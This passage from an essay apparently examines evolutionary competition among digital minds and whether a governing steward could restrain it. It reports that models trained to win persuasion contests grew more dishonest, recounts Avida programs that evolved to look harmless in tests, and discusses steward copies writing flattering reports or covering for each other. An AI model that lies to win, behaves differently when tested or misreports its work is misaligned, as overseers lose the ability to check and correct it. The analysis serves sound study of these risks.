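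The table gives the results for text feedback. "Contests won" is the percentage of contests the trained model won against the untrained version, so 50% would mean no improvement. The other rows give the share of messages with each fault.

| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: contests won | – | 50.5% | – | 55.9% |
| Sales: misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
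| Elections: contests won | – | 53.0% | – | 54.9% |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Elections: populist rhetoric | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Social media: contests won | – | 57.5% | – | 52.4% |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Social media: encouraging harmful behaviour | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |

Nearly every fault became more common. One trained model advertised a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention silicone, and another raised a bombing's death toll from 78 to 80. The biggest change, which the abstract reports as 188.6% more disinformation, was a rise from 1.7% to 4.8% in Qwen's posts. The abstract also pairs gains with harms that came from a different model or training method. For example, the 4.9% gain in votes was Llama's, but the 22.3% rise in disinformation beside it was Qwen's.

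The link between winning and lying was weaker than the headline figures suggest. Qwen's misrepresentation in sales rose by about two fifths, from roughly 9 pitches in 1,024 to 13, but the model won hardly any more customers. Llama's social media posts became more popular and more accurate. When El and Zou repeated the experiment with characters defined only by facts such as age and income, misrepresentation and populism rose again, but election disinformation didn't change on average and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly. The persuasive gains carried over to real people, at least in sales, where they preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons.

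Pressure to win made the models less honest in most of the tests although nobody asked them to lie, which is some evidence for Carlsmith's point about moral constraints. It is much weaker evidence about populations that reproduce, because training on winning messages resembles a single round of selection among a model's habits, and no model left more descendants than another. The simulated customers saw only the pitches, so they couldn't catch a false claim, warn their friends or refuse to buy again, and those are the mechanisms that Millidge thinks give honesty an advantage. A lineage of lawyers that cheated its clients would have to keep finding new ones who hadn't heard of it. But it would go through thousands of rounds of copying, and if its lies were hard enough to detect, a very small profit on each would be enough for it to spread.

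## What could a steward do to stop or redirect selection?

If people with good values can't count on winning the competition, a steward might change its terms. Bostrom saw only two ways to do this. Society could stop highly competitive types from coming into existence, or it could change the rules so that people who keep their leisure and their inner lives multiply as fast as their competitors. He thought the first could help only a little, and the second would work only if a single authority applied it everywhere.

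### Keeping competitive types from appearing

Copying errors are the easiest source of new types to eliminate. A steward could compare each new copy with the original several times before switching it on. If each check misses one fault in a million, three independent checks would all miss only one in 10¹⁸. For biological people, Bostrom suggests screening embryos for new mutations, or cloning, which avoids the reshuffling of genes in ordinary reproduction.

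But a perfect copy can still turn into someone quite different. She may pick up new ideas, enhance her concentration, or combine rented modules that nobody has used together before, and the effects may be impossible to predict. To be safe, the steward would have to ban most enhancement and experimentation, along with most changes to society. Bostrom thinks such a "fossilized world" would be undesirable in itself.

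Some people alive today would upload if they could, make many copies of themselves and gladly give up their leisure to make more. Even if they started as one person in a million, their copies could come to dominate the population. Bostrom sees no way to remove such people from the population that is both practical and ethical. A steward could refuse to upload them, but it would have to judge people on what they might do later, and those it accepted could still change.

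He does see some uses for prevention, such as laws against building powerful AI with goals hostile to human values. He also suggests a voluntary "safety pact". Before altering her mind, an upload copies herself and authorizes the copy to undo the alteration within a set time if it thinks she has changed for the worse. A steward could enforce such pacts, and they might spare many people changes they would have hated. The pacts wouldn't stop someone who wants to become a workaholic, because her copy would want it too.

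### Taxing the winners

Bostrom's second option is to change which types are fit. Laws and customs already help determine which types are strong, so he rejects the idea that this would mean propping up the weak. The steward wouldn't need to make the whole economy hospitable to people who love leisure, because competitive types are a threat only if they reduce such people's total resources.

A ban on outsourcing would be simple but wasteful. Suppose renting an arithmetic module saves an upload $30 a day and renting a language module saves her $4. A ban would cost her $34 a day. If the steward instead taxes each module at $10 a day, she keeps renting the arithmetic module but goes back to handling language herself. Bostrom prefers taxes to a ban, and would also subsidize people who don't outsource parts of their minds.

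A tax could also offset a difference in how hard people work. Suppose the wealth of hard workers grows by 10% in each period and the wealth of leisure-keepers by 8%. If the two groups start out equally rich and the steward does nothing, the leisure-keepers own only 1% of all wealth after about 250 periods. To prevent this, the steward takes a small part of the workers' wealth each period and gives it to the leisure-keepers. If leisure-keepers own a share x of all wealth, both groups grow equally fast when:

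levy on workers = 2x percentage points

growth of both groups = 10 − 2x per cent

With x at 0.1, the workers are nine times as rich as the leisure-keepers, so transferring 0.2% of the workers' wealth adds 1.8% to the leisure-keepers' wealth. Both groups' wealth then grows by 9.8%. The last column of the table shows how long an untaxed rival society, which starts equally rich and grows by 10%, would take to become ten times richer.

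| Leisure-keepers' share of wealth | Levy on workers' wealth | Growth of both groups | Periods until the rival is ten times richer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 9% | 250 |
| 10% | 0.2% | 9.8% | 1,270 |
| 1% | 0.02% | 9.98% | 12,700 |

Protecting a small minority takes only a very small levy, but the levy preserves only the share the minority still has at the start. A steward that waited 250 periods would cut the levy from 1% to 0.02%, but would have a fiftieth as much left to protect.

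The levy also has to make up for wealth that leisure-keepers pass to copies or heirs who prefer to work. Suppose 1% of their wealth passes this way each period and none comes back. Even if both groups' wealth otherwise grows equally fast, the leisure-keepers' share halves in 69 periods. To hold it at a tenth, the steward would have to raise the levy from 0.2% to about 0.32%. That is still small, so slow changes in preference needn't defeat the policy.

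However, the levy protects the leisure-keepers' wealth but not their share of the population. Workers content with bare hardware could use their nine tenths of the wealth to make thousands of times as many copies of themselves as the leisure-keepers. That might not harm the leisure-keepers directly, but it would matter a great deal if every copy had a vote.

### Why not let people pay for their own leisure?

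People who value leisure can spend their own money on it, so it isn't obvious that they need a subsidy. But Bostrom gives several reasons to doubt that a free market would protect them. Their property rights may fail, because workers who become much richer might rob them or persuade the government to pass unfair laws. People who value leisure may also change their values over time.

His other reason applies even if nobody steals and nobody changes. Suppose a million uploads would each pay $50 to ensure that people who enjoy long dinners still exist in ten thousand years, and a fund of $20 million would secure this. They would all be better off if each paid $20. But each knows that her own $20 will make almost no difference and that she will get the benefit whether she pays or not, so the fund stays empty. A steward that collected the $20 from each of them would be giving them something they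 all wanted, which is much easier to justify than a levy on workers who have no interest in the dinners.

Most resources in space don't belong to anyone yet, so even perfect protection for existing owners would let the fastest expanders claim everything else. A steward could divide up the unclaimed resources before anyone set out, or postpone settlement until it knew how to enforce its rules at a distance.

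### Rationing copies

If the steward limited Hanson's $25-a-day lawyer to a few copies, wages would stay higher and the other lawyers could still afford to take evenings off. The limit would protect leisure without the steward having to decide who deserved a subsidy.

A cap on each lineage's growth would slow selection a great deal but wouldn't end it. Suppose each lineage may grow by up to 2% a year, and one upload in a million always uses the full allowance while everyone else uses half. The faster copiers would become half the population after about 1,400 years. Under free copying, the uploads who doubled every week reached that share in twenty weeks.

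The steward would also have to decide whether lineages may sell their allowances. If sales are allowed, rich and thrifty lineages will buy from poorer ones, and selection for wealth will return. But a ban would stop someone who badly wants another copy from buying an allowance that someone else doesn't need. The steward could also require parents to give every copy enough capital to live on. That would keep a public income scheme from going bankrupt, but it would again favour the rich.

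A limit on the number of copies is easy to get around. Uploads can run at different speeds, as Shulman notes, and one that runs ten times as fast can do roughly the work of ten. A superorganism that deletes each worker after an hour could make millions of copies a year without ever having many at once. Rationing computing power would close both loopholes, since extra copies and extra speed both use it. But people could still edit out their own taste for leisure to earn more with the computing power they had.

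### Would the rules have to cover everyone?

Bostrom thinks only a singleton could control evolution, mainly because of the untaxed rival in the table. A single country might manage selection among its own citizens, but unless its rules also happened to maximise output, it would grow more slowly than countries without them. Selection would then act on countries. Those that taxed hard work would become a smaller part of the world or give up the tax, and they might do so early if they foresaw this.

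With a levy of 0.2%, the rival needs 1,270 periods to become ten times richer. If a period is a year, that takes more than a thousand years, and a country might reasonably ignore the danger. But if an upload economy doubled every month, it would grow by 10% about every four days. A period would then last about four days, and the same gap would open in less than fifteen years.

Shulman makes a similar argument about national rules on uploads. A country that banned self-sacrificing workers could quickly fall far behind a country that used them, which might also be more willing to fight. He imagines two powers, each able to destroy the other by striking first, although retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's people. Ordinary people would see attacking as a nine in ten chance of death. A superorganism could restore its lost members from backups as it built new hardware with the spoils.

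Bostrom's singleton needn't be oppressive or even very noticeable. It could be a democratic world government, a superintelligent machine, a stable alliance, or even a moral code that everyone shares and enforces. It could permit experiments, as long as it kept the power to step in later. A steward that governs everyone would be a singleton, while one that serves a single country or planet would have the same problem as any other local power.

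Bostrom suggests that without a singleton, leisure-keepers and their competitors probably wouldn't form two opposing armies, because each side could find useful allies on the other. If advanced minds could prove that they were permanently committed to an alliance, some leisure-keepers might join the winning side in exchange for permanent protection. The winning alliance would then be a singleton, but Bostrom thinks it would be better to create one without a war.

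His claim is too strong in one respect. If defence has the advantage over attack, a country that grows a little more slowly can keep its dinners and lose only the unclaimed resources that its neighbours reach first.

### Three ways out

Assadi names three conditions, any of which might prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong coordination between separate powers, or defence dominance. None guarantees success. A world government, for example, might decide not to interfere.

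Over the long run of history, human organisations have grown larger, from foraging bands to cities, empires and a connected world economy. But no state has ever ruled the whole world. Assadi discusses two ways one might arise, voluntary agreement and conquest. The industrial revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1% to about 15%. A similar leap by a country that already had 15% might leave it richer than all the others combined.

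Separate powers can sometimes restrain themselves without a government over them. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, risked exhausting their waters. They limited the number of licences, divided the fishing grounds into numbered spots and drew lots for them, and each boat moved one spot along every day. The fishers enforced the system by watching one another. Lineages of uploads could license copies in a similar way, but an unlicensed copy on a distant computer is harder to detect than an unlicensed boat.

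Bargaining often breaks down because one side can't trust the other's promises. Suppose two powers agree that the first would have a 60% chance of winning a war, so they avoid the fight by giving it 60% of the disputed territory. The first power is now stronger and may demand more. Assadi mentions two remedies. Each side could deposit money that it would forfeit if it broke the agreement, or the two could build "treaty bots", robots that enforce the agreement on their own.

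Treaty bots are useful only if neither side can tamper with them. A programming contest in 2015 showed how hard tampering is to rule out. Contestants had to write software for inspecting nuclear weapons that looked honest to expert readers but secretly cheated. A country could have made the winning program accept an object with very little nuclear material as a real warhead, which would have let it pretend to dismantle weapons it had kept.

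Shulman suggests using uploads as inspectors. Each power would supply copies of people it trusted, and joint teams of these copies would search every country for violations. Any member could raise the alarm. Members could send only short, public messages, so it would be hard to hide a code in one, and the teams would regularly return to an earlier saved state, forgetting any secrets they had seen. These precautions would make it safer to let a rival's inspectors in, though someone would still have to check the software that the inspectors ran on.

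Assadi's historical example of the third condition is the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean. Farmers took over the mainland, but foragers on the islands kept their way of life because nobody had ships good enough to reach them. Most of the islands lost this protection when navigation improved.

Assadi combines the three conditions into a minimum probability for an evolutionary future. If such a future is certain whenever all three conditions fail, then:

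P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defence, given neither of the others)

He doesn't give numbers. Someone who put the three probabilities at 60%, 60% and 50% would get a minimum of 18%. If she also thought there was a 20% chance that humanity would first go extinct or lose control to AI, the minimum would fall to about 14%. To get below 1%, she would need to be almost 80% confident that each condition would hold if the earlier ones had failed, and few people have good grounds for so much confidence about the distant future.

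The starting assumption is disputable, because competition might be mild or might lead somewhere people would have chosen anyway. The calculation is most useful for showing where a steward would make a difference. A steward with worldwide authority would meet the first condition immediately, and the remaining doubt is how long it would last. Assadi points out that a world government could last a million years and still cover only a tiny part of the Earth's habitable future.

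### Keeping a policy for millions of years

Human governments rarely keep a policy for even a few centuries. *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, 2022) argues that AI could remove most of the usual reasons for this. It concludes that AI would make it technically possible to preserve a detailed statement of somebody's values and to build institutions that competently pursued those values for millions, and perhaps trillions, of years.

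The argument relies heavily on digital storage. If ten separate archives each have a 1% chance of failing in a given year, and the failures are independent, all ten will fail in the same year about once in 10²⁰ years. In any other year, the steward can restore the failed archives from the surviving ones. A steward could also save minds that understood the original policy. If a new case came up ten thousand years later, the steward could wake a fresh copy of one and ask what the policy's writers had meant.

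The argument is weakest in assuming that the archives fail independently. A fire would destroy only one, but a rebel with the right passwords might alter all ten. The argument also requires an institution so powerful that no outsider can overthrow it, which raises worries about tyranny. Even a durable steward won't resist selection if it is permanently instructed to follow the current majority.

Distance makes all of this harder. Bostrom suggests that a singleton could send out only settlers who deeply want to obey its basic laws, one of which would require their descendants to want the same. But if each new colony has one chance in a thousand of breaking away, then in a chain of a thousand colonies, each founded by the last, there is a 63% chance that at least one breaks away.

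Bostrom therefore proposes making the checks stricter as technology improves. If the chance of failure halved with each new colony in the chain, the total chance of failure would never exceed 0.2%, however long the chain. But each colony may found several others, so the checks would have to improve faster than the colonies multiplied.

### The programs that played dead

The levy on hard workers has a practical flaw because a hard worker who passes for a leisure-keeper avoids it and also collects the subsidy. When leisure-keepers own a tenth of the wealth, her wealth grows by 11.8% a period while everyone else's grows by 9.8%. Pretending to be idle then brings as large an advantage as hard work did before the levy. Successful pretenders' share of all wealth could rise from one millionth to half in about 760 periods.

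Something like this has happened in a computer. *Evolvability tradeoffs in emergent digital replicators* (2015) describes Avida, a program in which small self-copying programs compete for memory and processor time. They pass their code to their offspring, with occasional mutations, and researchers can reward them for performing simple logical calculations. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), by Joel Lehman and colleagues, recounts an experiment in which Charles Ofria, one of Avida's developers, tried to stop such programs from evolving to copy themselves faster.

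Ofria wanted to study how the programs coped with harmful mutations, and faster copying would have confused the results. So he paused the system whenever a mutation occurred and measured the mutated program's copying rate in a separate test environment. If a mutant copied itself faster than its parent, he deleted it. Copying rates stayed level for a while and then began to rise again.

He found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. Mutants that stopped copying themselves when they received those inputs had spread, because they looked harmless in the test and multiplied quickly outside it. Ofria then gave the test the same random mixture of inputs as the normal environment. This helped, but copying rates still rose, because programs evolved to perform the rewarded calculations only some of the time. A program that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing,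 and many of those that passed would copy themselves faster afterwards. Ofria finally succeeded by tracking copying rates along each line of descent in the normal environment and removing any program as soon as it outpaced its ancestors.

These programs had no plan, yet mutation and selection were enough to defeat two reasonable tests designed by an expert. Uploads could also read the rules, discuss them and hire advisers. If a steward paid people to attend long dinners, for example, it would soon have a population that attended them but might not enjoy them.

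A steward could adapt Ofria's final method by taxing growth itself, whatever its cause. Any lineage whose wealth grew faster than a set rate would pay, so pretending to be idle wouldn't help. But the steward would also be taxing a lineage that got rich by curing a disease, and some lineages might avoid the tax by splitting into branches that looked unrelated.

Ofria could also observe every program in his small world and delete any of them. A steward would need to watch people almost as closely. Shulman thinks a police force of copies could do this, perhaps with one for every other resident, and warns that the same force could uphold a liberal constitution or a permanent dictatorship.

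### Selection inside the steward

A steward that governed billions of people would probably run many copies of itself, and selection could act on those too. If a few copies learned on the job to ask for larger budgets, and used the money to run more copies like themselves, they would gradually make up more of the steward, even if none of them meant to take over. Rewarding good performance could make this worse. If the steward gave more computing power to the departments that reported the best results, it would favour copies that wrote good reports, much as Ofria's test favoured programs that looked slow.

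The steward could stop such changes from building up by regularly replacing its officials with fresh copies, as Shulman's superorganisms do with their workers. But this would also erase each official's experience. Inspectors who were reset every evening, for example, would not remember a trick they had seen the day before. They could leave notes for their successors, but notes can also pass on bad habits, so the steward would have to inspect the notes as well.

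Living bodies face a similar problem. Each cell could leave more descendants, at least for a while, by dividing as fast as possible, and cancer results when cells do this. According to *Cancer across the tree of life*, complex many-celled life has evolved independently at least seven times, and each time it has needed ways to hold back cells that multiply at the body's expense.

Bodies use several layers of control to limit selection among their cells. *Cancer, collapse, and the politics of somatic evolution* describes genes that stop a damaged cell from dividing or make it destroy itself. In many tissues, only a few stem cells can keep renewing themselves, and their descendants do the tissue's work for a while and then die. This leaves few long-lived cells in which dangerous mutations can accumulate. The immune system attacks some of the cells that escape these controls.

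A steward could copy this arrangement by keeping a few sealed originals and giving its working copies no power to reproduce. Most animals start as a single cell, so a cancer usually dies with the body it grew in. The steward could get much the same effect by restarting a department from one trusted original.

These controls work well enough for most animals to grow up and breed, but they often fail eventually. *Principles of cooperation across systems* suggests that in advanced cancers, the cells may even evolve to cooperate with one another against the body. A steward that looked only for lone rebels might miss a whole department whose members covered for each other.

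Insect colonies rely more on their members to police one another. In most ants, bees and wasps, workers can't mate, but they can lay unfertilised eggs that develop into males. Each worker is more closely related to her own sons than to the queen's, so she would seem to gain by laying. *Mechanisms of social regulation change across colony development in an ant* describes how other workers stop workers from reproducing, by attacking nestmates with active ovaries or destroying their eggs.

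Biologists long explained this policing mainly by family ties. A worker shares a quarter of her genes with the queen's sons, three eighths with a full sister's son, and only an eighth with a half-sister's son. If the queen has mated with many males, most workers are half-sisters, and each does better to raise the queen's sons than her nestmates' sons. *Policing Relative Conflicts of Interest in Social Insects* (2004) reports that policing also makes the colony more efficient, so relatedness isn't the whole explanation. Policing doesn't always succeed. *Workers dominate male production in the neotropical bumblebee Bombus wilmattae* found that most males in that species were the sons of workers.

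Bodies and insect colonies show that a large group can hold back selection among its members for a long time, but they do so because it helps them compete. An animal whose cells multiplied freely would die young, and a colony whose workers all laid eggs would probably lose out to a better organised one. Competition with other animals and colonies therefore keeps their policing effective. A steward would restrain competition among people to protect something that gives no competitive advantage, and if it ruled everyone, it would have no rivals to outcompete it when its policing began to fail.

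## What is the case for letting selection run?

A levy on hard workers slows growth, a ration on copies stops people from having copies they want, and both need inspectors. Hanson has argued since 1994 that the drawbacks of such measures outweigh their benefits. He expects competition to keep changing his descendants, including their values, and he accepts this. Several writers who disagree with his conclusion share some of his reasons.

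### Would the selected lives be good?

Hanson defends choosing many poor copies over one rich self by comparing it to parenthood. Many people have children even though they could live more comfortably without them. He also expects most uploads to value life even when it is hard, because people who feel that way would make the most copies of themselves.

In *The Age of Em* he adds that poverty would be less harsh for uploads than it has been for humans. They needn't be hungry, ill, dirty or in pain. Most jobs would be at least modestly challenging, entertainment would be excellent, and workers who could no longer compete could retire in comfort. Poverty would carry little shame, because almost everyone would be poor. Nearly all humans lived on subsistence wages until a few centuries ago, and about a billion still do.

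Caplan replied in his Econlib review that a parent whose child faced such wages would take no comfort from this history. He also thinks Hanson dismisses cruelty too easily. Hanson expects employers to avoid inflicting pain because they rarely inflict it now. But today's workers can quit, and Caplan points out that fear of execution strongly motivated Stalin's nuclear scientists, who couldn't. Hanson himself warned in 1994 that thieves might steal one copy of an upload and torture millions of duplicates into working for them. The danger is real, but a steward could outlaw slavery and still let free uploads copy themselves as they pleased.

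In his 2016 review of the book, Scott Alexander doubts that competition would leave anyone to enjoy these lives. He imagines a battery company that replaces its inventor, workers and chief executive with software, borrows from automated banks and sells only to other automated companies. Every step is profitable, but the economy ends up growing for nobody's benefit. Hanson answered a similar worry in the comments under Caplan's review. He wrote that nobody knows of a part of the brain for self-awareness that one could remove and leave the rest working. That is true today, but people who can run and edit brains as software would learn much more about them.

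Even if every upload's life is worth living, many poor lives may add up to less well-being than one rich one. Suppose a lineage shares $100 a day among its members, and hardware costs $20 a day for each. Suppose also that each doubling of income above the level where life is barely worth living adds one unit of well-being. The table shows the lineage's total well-being if its members find life barely worth living at $25 a day, and if they are hardier and would find it so at $5, though $5 wouldn't cover their hardware.

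| Copies | Income each | Total well-being, minimum $25 | Total well-being, minimum $5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | 2.0 | 4.3 |
| 2 | $50 | 2.0 | 6.6 |
| 4 | $25 | 0 | 9.3 |
| 5 | $20 | −1.6 | 10.0 |

Hanson's claim holds only for the hardier upload. If wages stop falling at the lowest minimum that any upload will accept, the winning lineage has many members whose lives are barely worth living. If selection continues until most people's minimum is well below the rent on their hardware, their lives are well worth living even at subsistence level. Hanson's case therefore looks stronger in the long run than in the early years, at least by the copies' own estimate of their lives. Anyone who cares more about average welfare than total welfare would still choose the single rich upload.

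People who refuse to copy themselves might also do well. Hanson says they could stop working and keep getting richer if they own shares in the firms that lend to uploads. Caplan is less sure that they would keep their property. Uploads might experience thousands of years in one calendar year. If that year spanned a hundred upload generations, each with a 0.5% chance of seizing the humans' wealth, the chance of a seizure would be about 40% a year. Yet Caplan also expects employers to pick uploads so docile that the danger would be small, and he ends by hoping that the age of uploads comes.

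### Descendants who differ from their ancestors

Many people who could accept poor but happy descendants would still be disturbed by descendants with entirely different values. In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* (2023), Hanson argues that our descendants would soon have unfamiliar values even if nobody built AI or uploads. Cultures have changed greatly over the past 100,000 years, at roughly the pace of technology and the economy, and he expects that pace to rise more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. He thinks most people would have voted against most past changes if they had seen them coming, and that progress happened partly because they didn't.

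On this view, people who fear artificial descendants more than biological ones are being partial to their own kind. Hanson wrote in *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023) that we must free artificial descendants to adapt and to choose what they become. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares later published a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, Hanson (2025) paraphrases one of their premises as the claim that knowing evolution or training shaped a mind reveals little about what it will want in new conditions. Evolution shaped humans too, so the premise applies equally to future people.

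Hanson expects the changes to be large. *On Evolved Values* (2021) predicts that, after enough selection, people will know that they want more descendants and will treat everything else as a means to that. He called this one of the most disturbing theoretical predictions he knew. In *More On Evolved Values* he partly changed his mind, because people use their stated values to attract allies, and different alliances need different values to advertise. Evolved minds might therefore keep varied and sincere-looking ideals, much as humans do, while a hidden part of them pursued reproduction.

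Refusing to trust people with different values can also lead to an absurd conclusion. In *An Even Deeper Atheism*, Carlsmith examines the idea that value is fragile, meaning that a powerful agent whose goals are even slightly wrong will produce a worthless future. If that is true of AI, it may be true of other humans, whose goals also differ from one's own. It may even be true of one's later self, since reading a book or falling in love can change what a person wants. Someone who followed this reasoning fully would conclude that only her present self could safely rule the world. Carlsmith rejects this conclusion and offers it as a warning. A steward that treated every change in taste as a loss would have to prevent the ordinary changes that come with growing up.

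Hanson may exaggerate how much people have changed. Caplan finds Shakespeare's characters and the Roman historians at least as believable as their modern counterparts. In Lantz's *Tales from the Drift Wars*, a speaker called Katja suggests that methods change while core values, such as experiencing happiness, stay much the same. Hanson answers that ancient people cared much less about happiness than we do.

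A better reply is to object to how selection changes values, not to how different the new values are. Someone who changes her mind because she has learned something has a reason for her new view. Selection can remove a value without giving anyone a reason to reject it, as when uploads who love long dinners disappear because they bought fewer copies of themselves. Hanson would say that our own values also arose mostly through competition and accident, and he may be right. But good luck with past changes doesn't oblige anyone to accept every future one. He imagines descendants who use text so much that they give up speech and lose interest in music, and he finds that tolerable. Many people would agree with him about music and still want to prevent a future without conscious experience.

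### Is fitness a mark of worth?

Some people go further and treat fitness as a mark of worth. Selection shaped the minds that hold all our values, from fairness to the love of children. If it produced those values, we might trust it to produce the next ones. The Jesuit palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin gave the idea a religious form, in which evolution leads towards God.

*Evolutionary Success* (2023) considers the idea that just as a tennis player succeeds by winning, because winning is built into the game, a species might succeed by doing whatever evolution favours. It objects that "success" implies praise, which makes it a strange word for a neutral description of what happened. Bostrom similarly argues that a germ that killed all mammals would have proved fitter than they were, but the world would not be better for it. Assadi allows that fitness and goodness may be correlated,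 since evolution has produced many good things, but they remain different properties.

A steward also gets no guidance from equating fitness with worth, because fitness depends on the rules of the competition. A tennis player who wins on clay may lose on grass, and saying that the best player should win doesn't settle which surface to use. If a steward taxes hard workers until people who keep some leisure multiply just as fast, the two types are equally fit, and anyone who equates fitness with worth must call them equally good. A steward that kept its power for a million years would itself count as fit, so its critics could not appeal to fitness against it.

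Hanson makes a more practical argument in *Our Big Oops*. Lineages that adapt badly disappear, so anyone who wants to achieve something through distant descendants needs those descendants to survive. The argument is sound, but it requires only that they be fit enough to last, not that they multiply as fast as possible.

### Cultures that nothing tests

*Our Big Oops* also explains why Hanson has come to think that modern humans face too little selection, a problem he was calling cultural drift by early 2025. Humans owe most of their success to copying one another's behaviour, but copying spreads bad habits as well as good ones. Three centuries ago there were hundreds of thousands of largely separate peasant cultures. War, famine or disease soon weakened any culture whose customs didn't work, and its neighbours took its place. These cultures have since merged into a few hundred nations, and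 then into something close to a single culture of the world's elites. The world now changes faster, activists rewrite customs for reasons that have little to do with survival, and cultures hardly ever die. Hanson compares this to driving faster on a winding road while the steering gets looser. He counts low birth rates as the clearest symptom, and suspects that rising mental illness and excessive regulation are others.

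Selection can limit a harmful habit even when nobody has noticed the problem. Suppose that in each round of copying, 1% of people without a harmful habit pick it up, and people with the habit leave 10% fewer copies than others. The habit levels off at a tenth of the population, because at that point selection removes it as fast as it arises. If a steward ensures that everyone multiplies equally, nothing removes the habit, and after 100 rounds 63% of people have it. The steward could look for the habit and correct it, but would first have to recognise it as harmful.

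Values would therefore drift even if competition stopped, and a steward with a single set of approved customs might produce the uniform culture that Hanson fears. He mentions that uploads could be a new source of selection, but only if they are free to develop their own cultures.

Hanson's forecast is much more doubtful than the mechanism. He expects the world's population to fall and innovation to halt, until insular religious groups such as the Amish, which double every twenty years, take over. At that rate a group of two million would reach eight billion in 240 years, if nobody left. *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, a reply by someone who interviewed him, agrees that modern culture is badly adapted but doubts that it will collapse. Hanson relies on a model by the economist Charles Jones, who says his results "are not a forecast". The reply also quotes Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson,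 who study cultural evolution and think that schools and research institutions have made innovation depend much less on population size. Hanson admits that cheap human-level AI could keep innovation going as the population shrinks. A world with a steward already has such AI, so the threat to innovation largely disappears there.

"Badly adapted" also means only that a culture leaves few successors. Small families and long dinners may make a culture badly adapted in this sense and still be what its members most want to keep. The reply points out a circularity here, because people want to preserve parts of their culture despite selection, and Hanson blames that wish for the culture's decline.

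His own remedies are harsh. He says that breaking the world into small, insular groups would help, and that more poverty, war and disease might, but he admits that these would be very harmful and might not work. A steward could test customs more gently by letting many communities live by different rules, publishing the results, letting people move, and making sure that no one starved when a community failed. This would miss some of what ruthless selection would reveal, since people might move to the most pleasant community even if it was slowly failing.

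### A government with no rivals

A steward strong enough to restrain selection everywhere could do much worse things with its power. Caplan's essay *The Totalitarian Threat*, which Assadi quotes, explains why a worldwide tyranny might last longer than earlier ones. There would be no freer country to make its rulers doubt their system, and no rival to overtake them if the economy stagnated. Stagnation might even keep them in power, because "Avoid all change" is a simpler rule than avoiding only the changes that threaten the regime. A steward whose task was to prevent unwanted changes in people's values would already be close to following that rule.

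Hanson thinks that even a benevolent world government would decay. Bodies age, and legal systems, software and firms also seem to get worse with age. Competition replaces them, but a world government would have no rival to replace it. He also suspects that central rulers would be reluctant to let people settle distant places that were hard to control.

Carlsmith shares many of these fears. He compares the effort to control one's successors to Cronus eating his children so that none could overthrow him. He says that people who favour control tend to picture the version they would like best, and that they may get something far worse. He also worries about an end to exploration and a world in which everyone is alike. Still, he concludes that the best futures would probably require a good deal of restraint, at least on power-maximisers, because unlimited competition might be terrible too.

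These risks need weighing against each other. Assadi measures the tractability of value erosion by how much an effort to prevent it would lower its probability. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a powerful steward could cut that probability from 40% to 25% but would add a 10% risk of permanent tyranny. That is worthwhile only if tyranny is less than one and a half times as bad as value erosion. A steward with narrow powers might cut the probability only to 32% and add a 1% risk of tyranny, which would be worthwhile unless tyranny was more than eight times as bad. A weaker policy can therefore be the better one.

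The steward could fight decay by restoring itself and its officials from saved versions, but they would lose what they had learned since. Leaving selection alone doesn't guarantee freedom either, because one lineage might defeat all the others and rule alone, and nobody would have had a chance to limit its powers beforehand.

### Competitors from outside

Even if a steward restrains everyone on Earth, they might meet others it doesn't govern. Hanson expects Earth's descendants to meet expanding alien civilisations in roughly a billion years, and he says in *On Evolved Values* that stopping evolution would work only until then. Assadi notes that the coordination problem returns whenever civilisations from two planets meet. A civilisation that had given up its most competitive members might lose to one that hadn't.

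Carlsmith accepts that a restrained civilisation would lose to fully developed power-maximisers, or waste a great deal on an arms race with them. But he thinks life may be so rare that nobody else is within reach. *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (2024) gives a more hopeful picture of aliens, because it treats morality as an evolved solution to problems of cooperation. It also points out that colonists take up space, so their numbers can't grow exponentially for long.

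Because the speed of expansion has a limit, a civilisation would lose very little through temporary restraint. Suppose two civilisations start a billion light years apart and expand towards each other at half the speed of light. If one of them waits a million years to decide what it wants to protect, it covers 0.05% less distance before they meet. If it travels 10% more slowly the whole way, it covers about 5% less. That is still a modest loss if it can defend what it holds. But if attackers have the advantage, it could lose everything through a small weakness, and the steward would have to exempt defence from its restraints.

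Human rivals are a much nearer danger if the steward governs only one country. That is a reason to seek agreements with neighbours early, while the levies needed are small and no country is far ahead.

### Would resistance fail anyway?

Hanson argued in 1994 that without a world government or strong treaties, banning uploads or copying would only delay them until some country allowed them. Even under a world government, people might hide their copies with cryptography. Delay could also make the change worse because computers would keep improving, so the first uploads would run faster and cost less. They could fill most jobs before anyone else had a chance, and the shock might lead to conflict.

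Selection can also favour people who are good at influencing the authority that restrains it. *On Evolved Values* says that if a democratic world government decides who may reproduce, people will be selected for their influence over it. Under a dictator, those who gain his favour will multiply. A steward that granted copying licences to people who made a good case for one would end up with a population skilled at making such cases.

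Assadi adds that people who worry about value erosion often do so because they think competition shapes history more than deliberate choice does. If so, they should also doubt their own power to prevent it. But many disadvantageous practices survive for a long time. Countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer, and constitutions and religions have kept features that give no obvious advantage. Technology now changes too quickly for the best practices of one period to spread before the next begins, but Assadi warns that selection might catch up if progress slowed.

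These are good reasons to expect any particular rule to fail eventually, but a rule that protected leisure for ten thousand years would do a great deal of good before it failed. The steward could also influence where selection leads without stopping it. In a note added to *On Evolved Values*, Hanson grants that under some conditions the people who reproduce most may also promote other things worth having, but he doubts that anyone could maintain those conditions for long. Bostrom's taxes and subsidies are meant to create such conditions, and a steward could revise the taxes as people found ways around them.

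### How much restraint these arguments rule out

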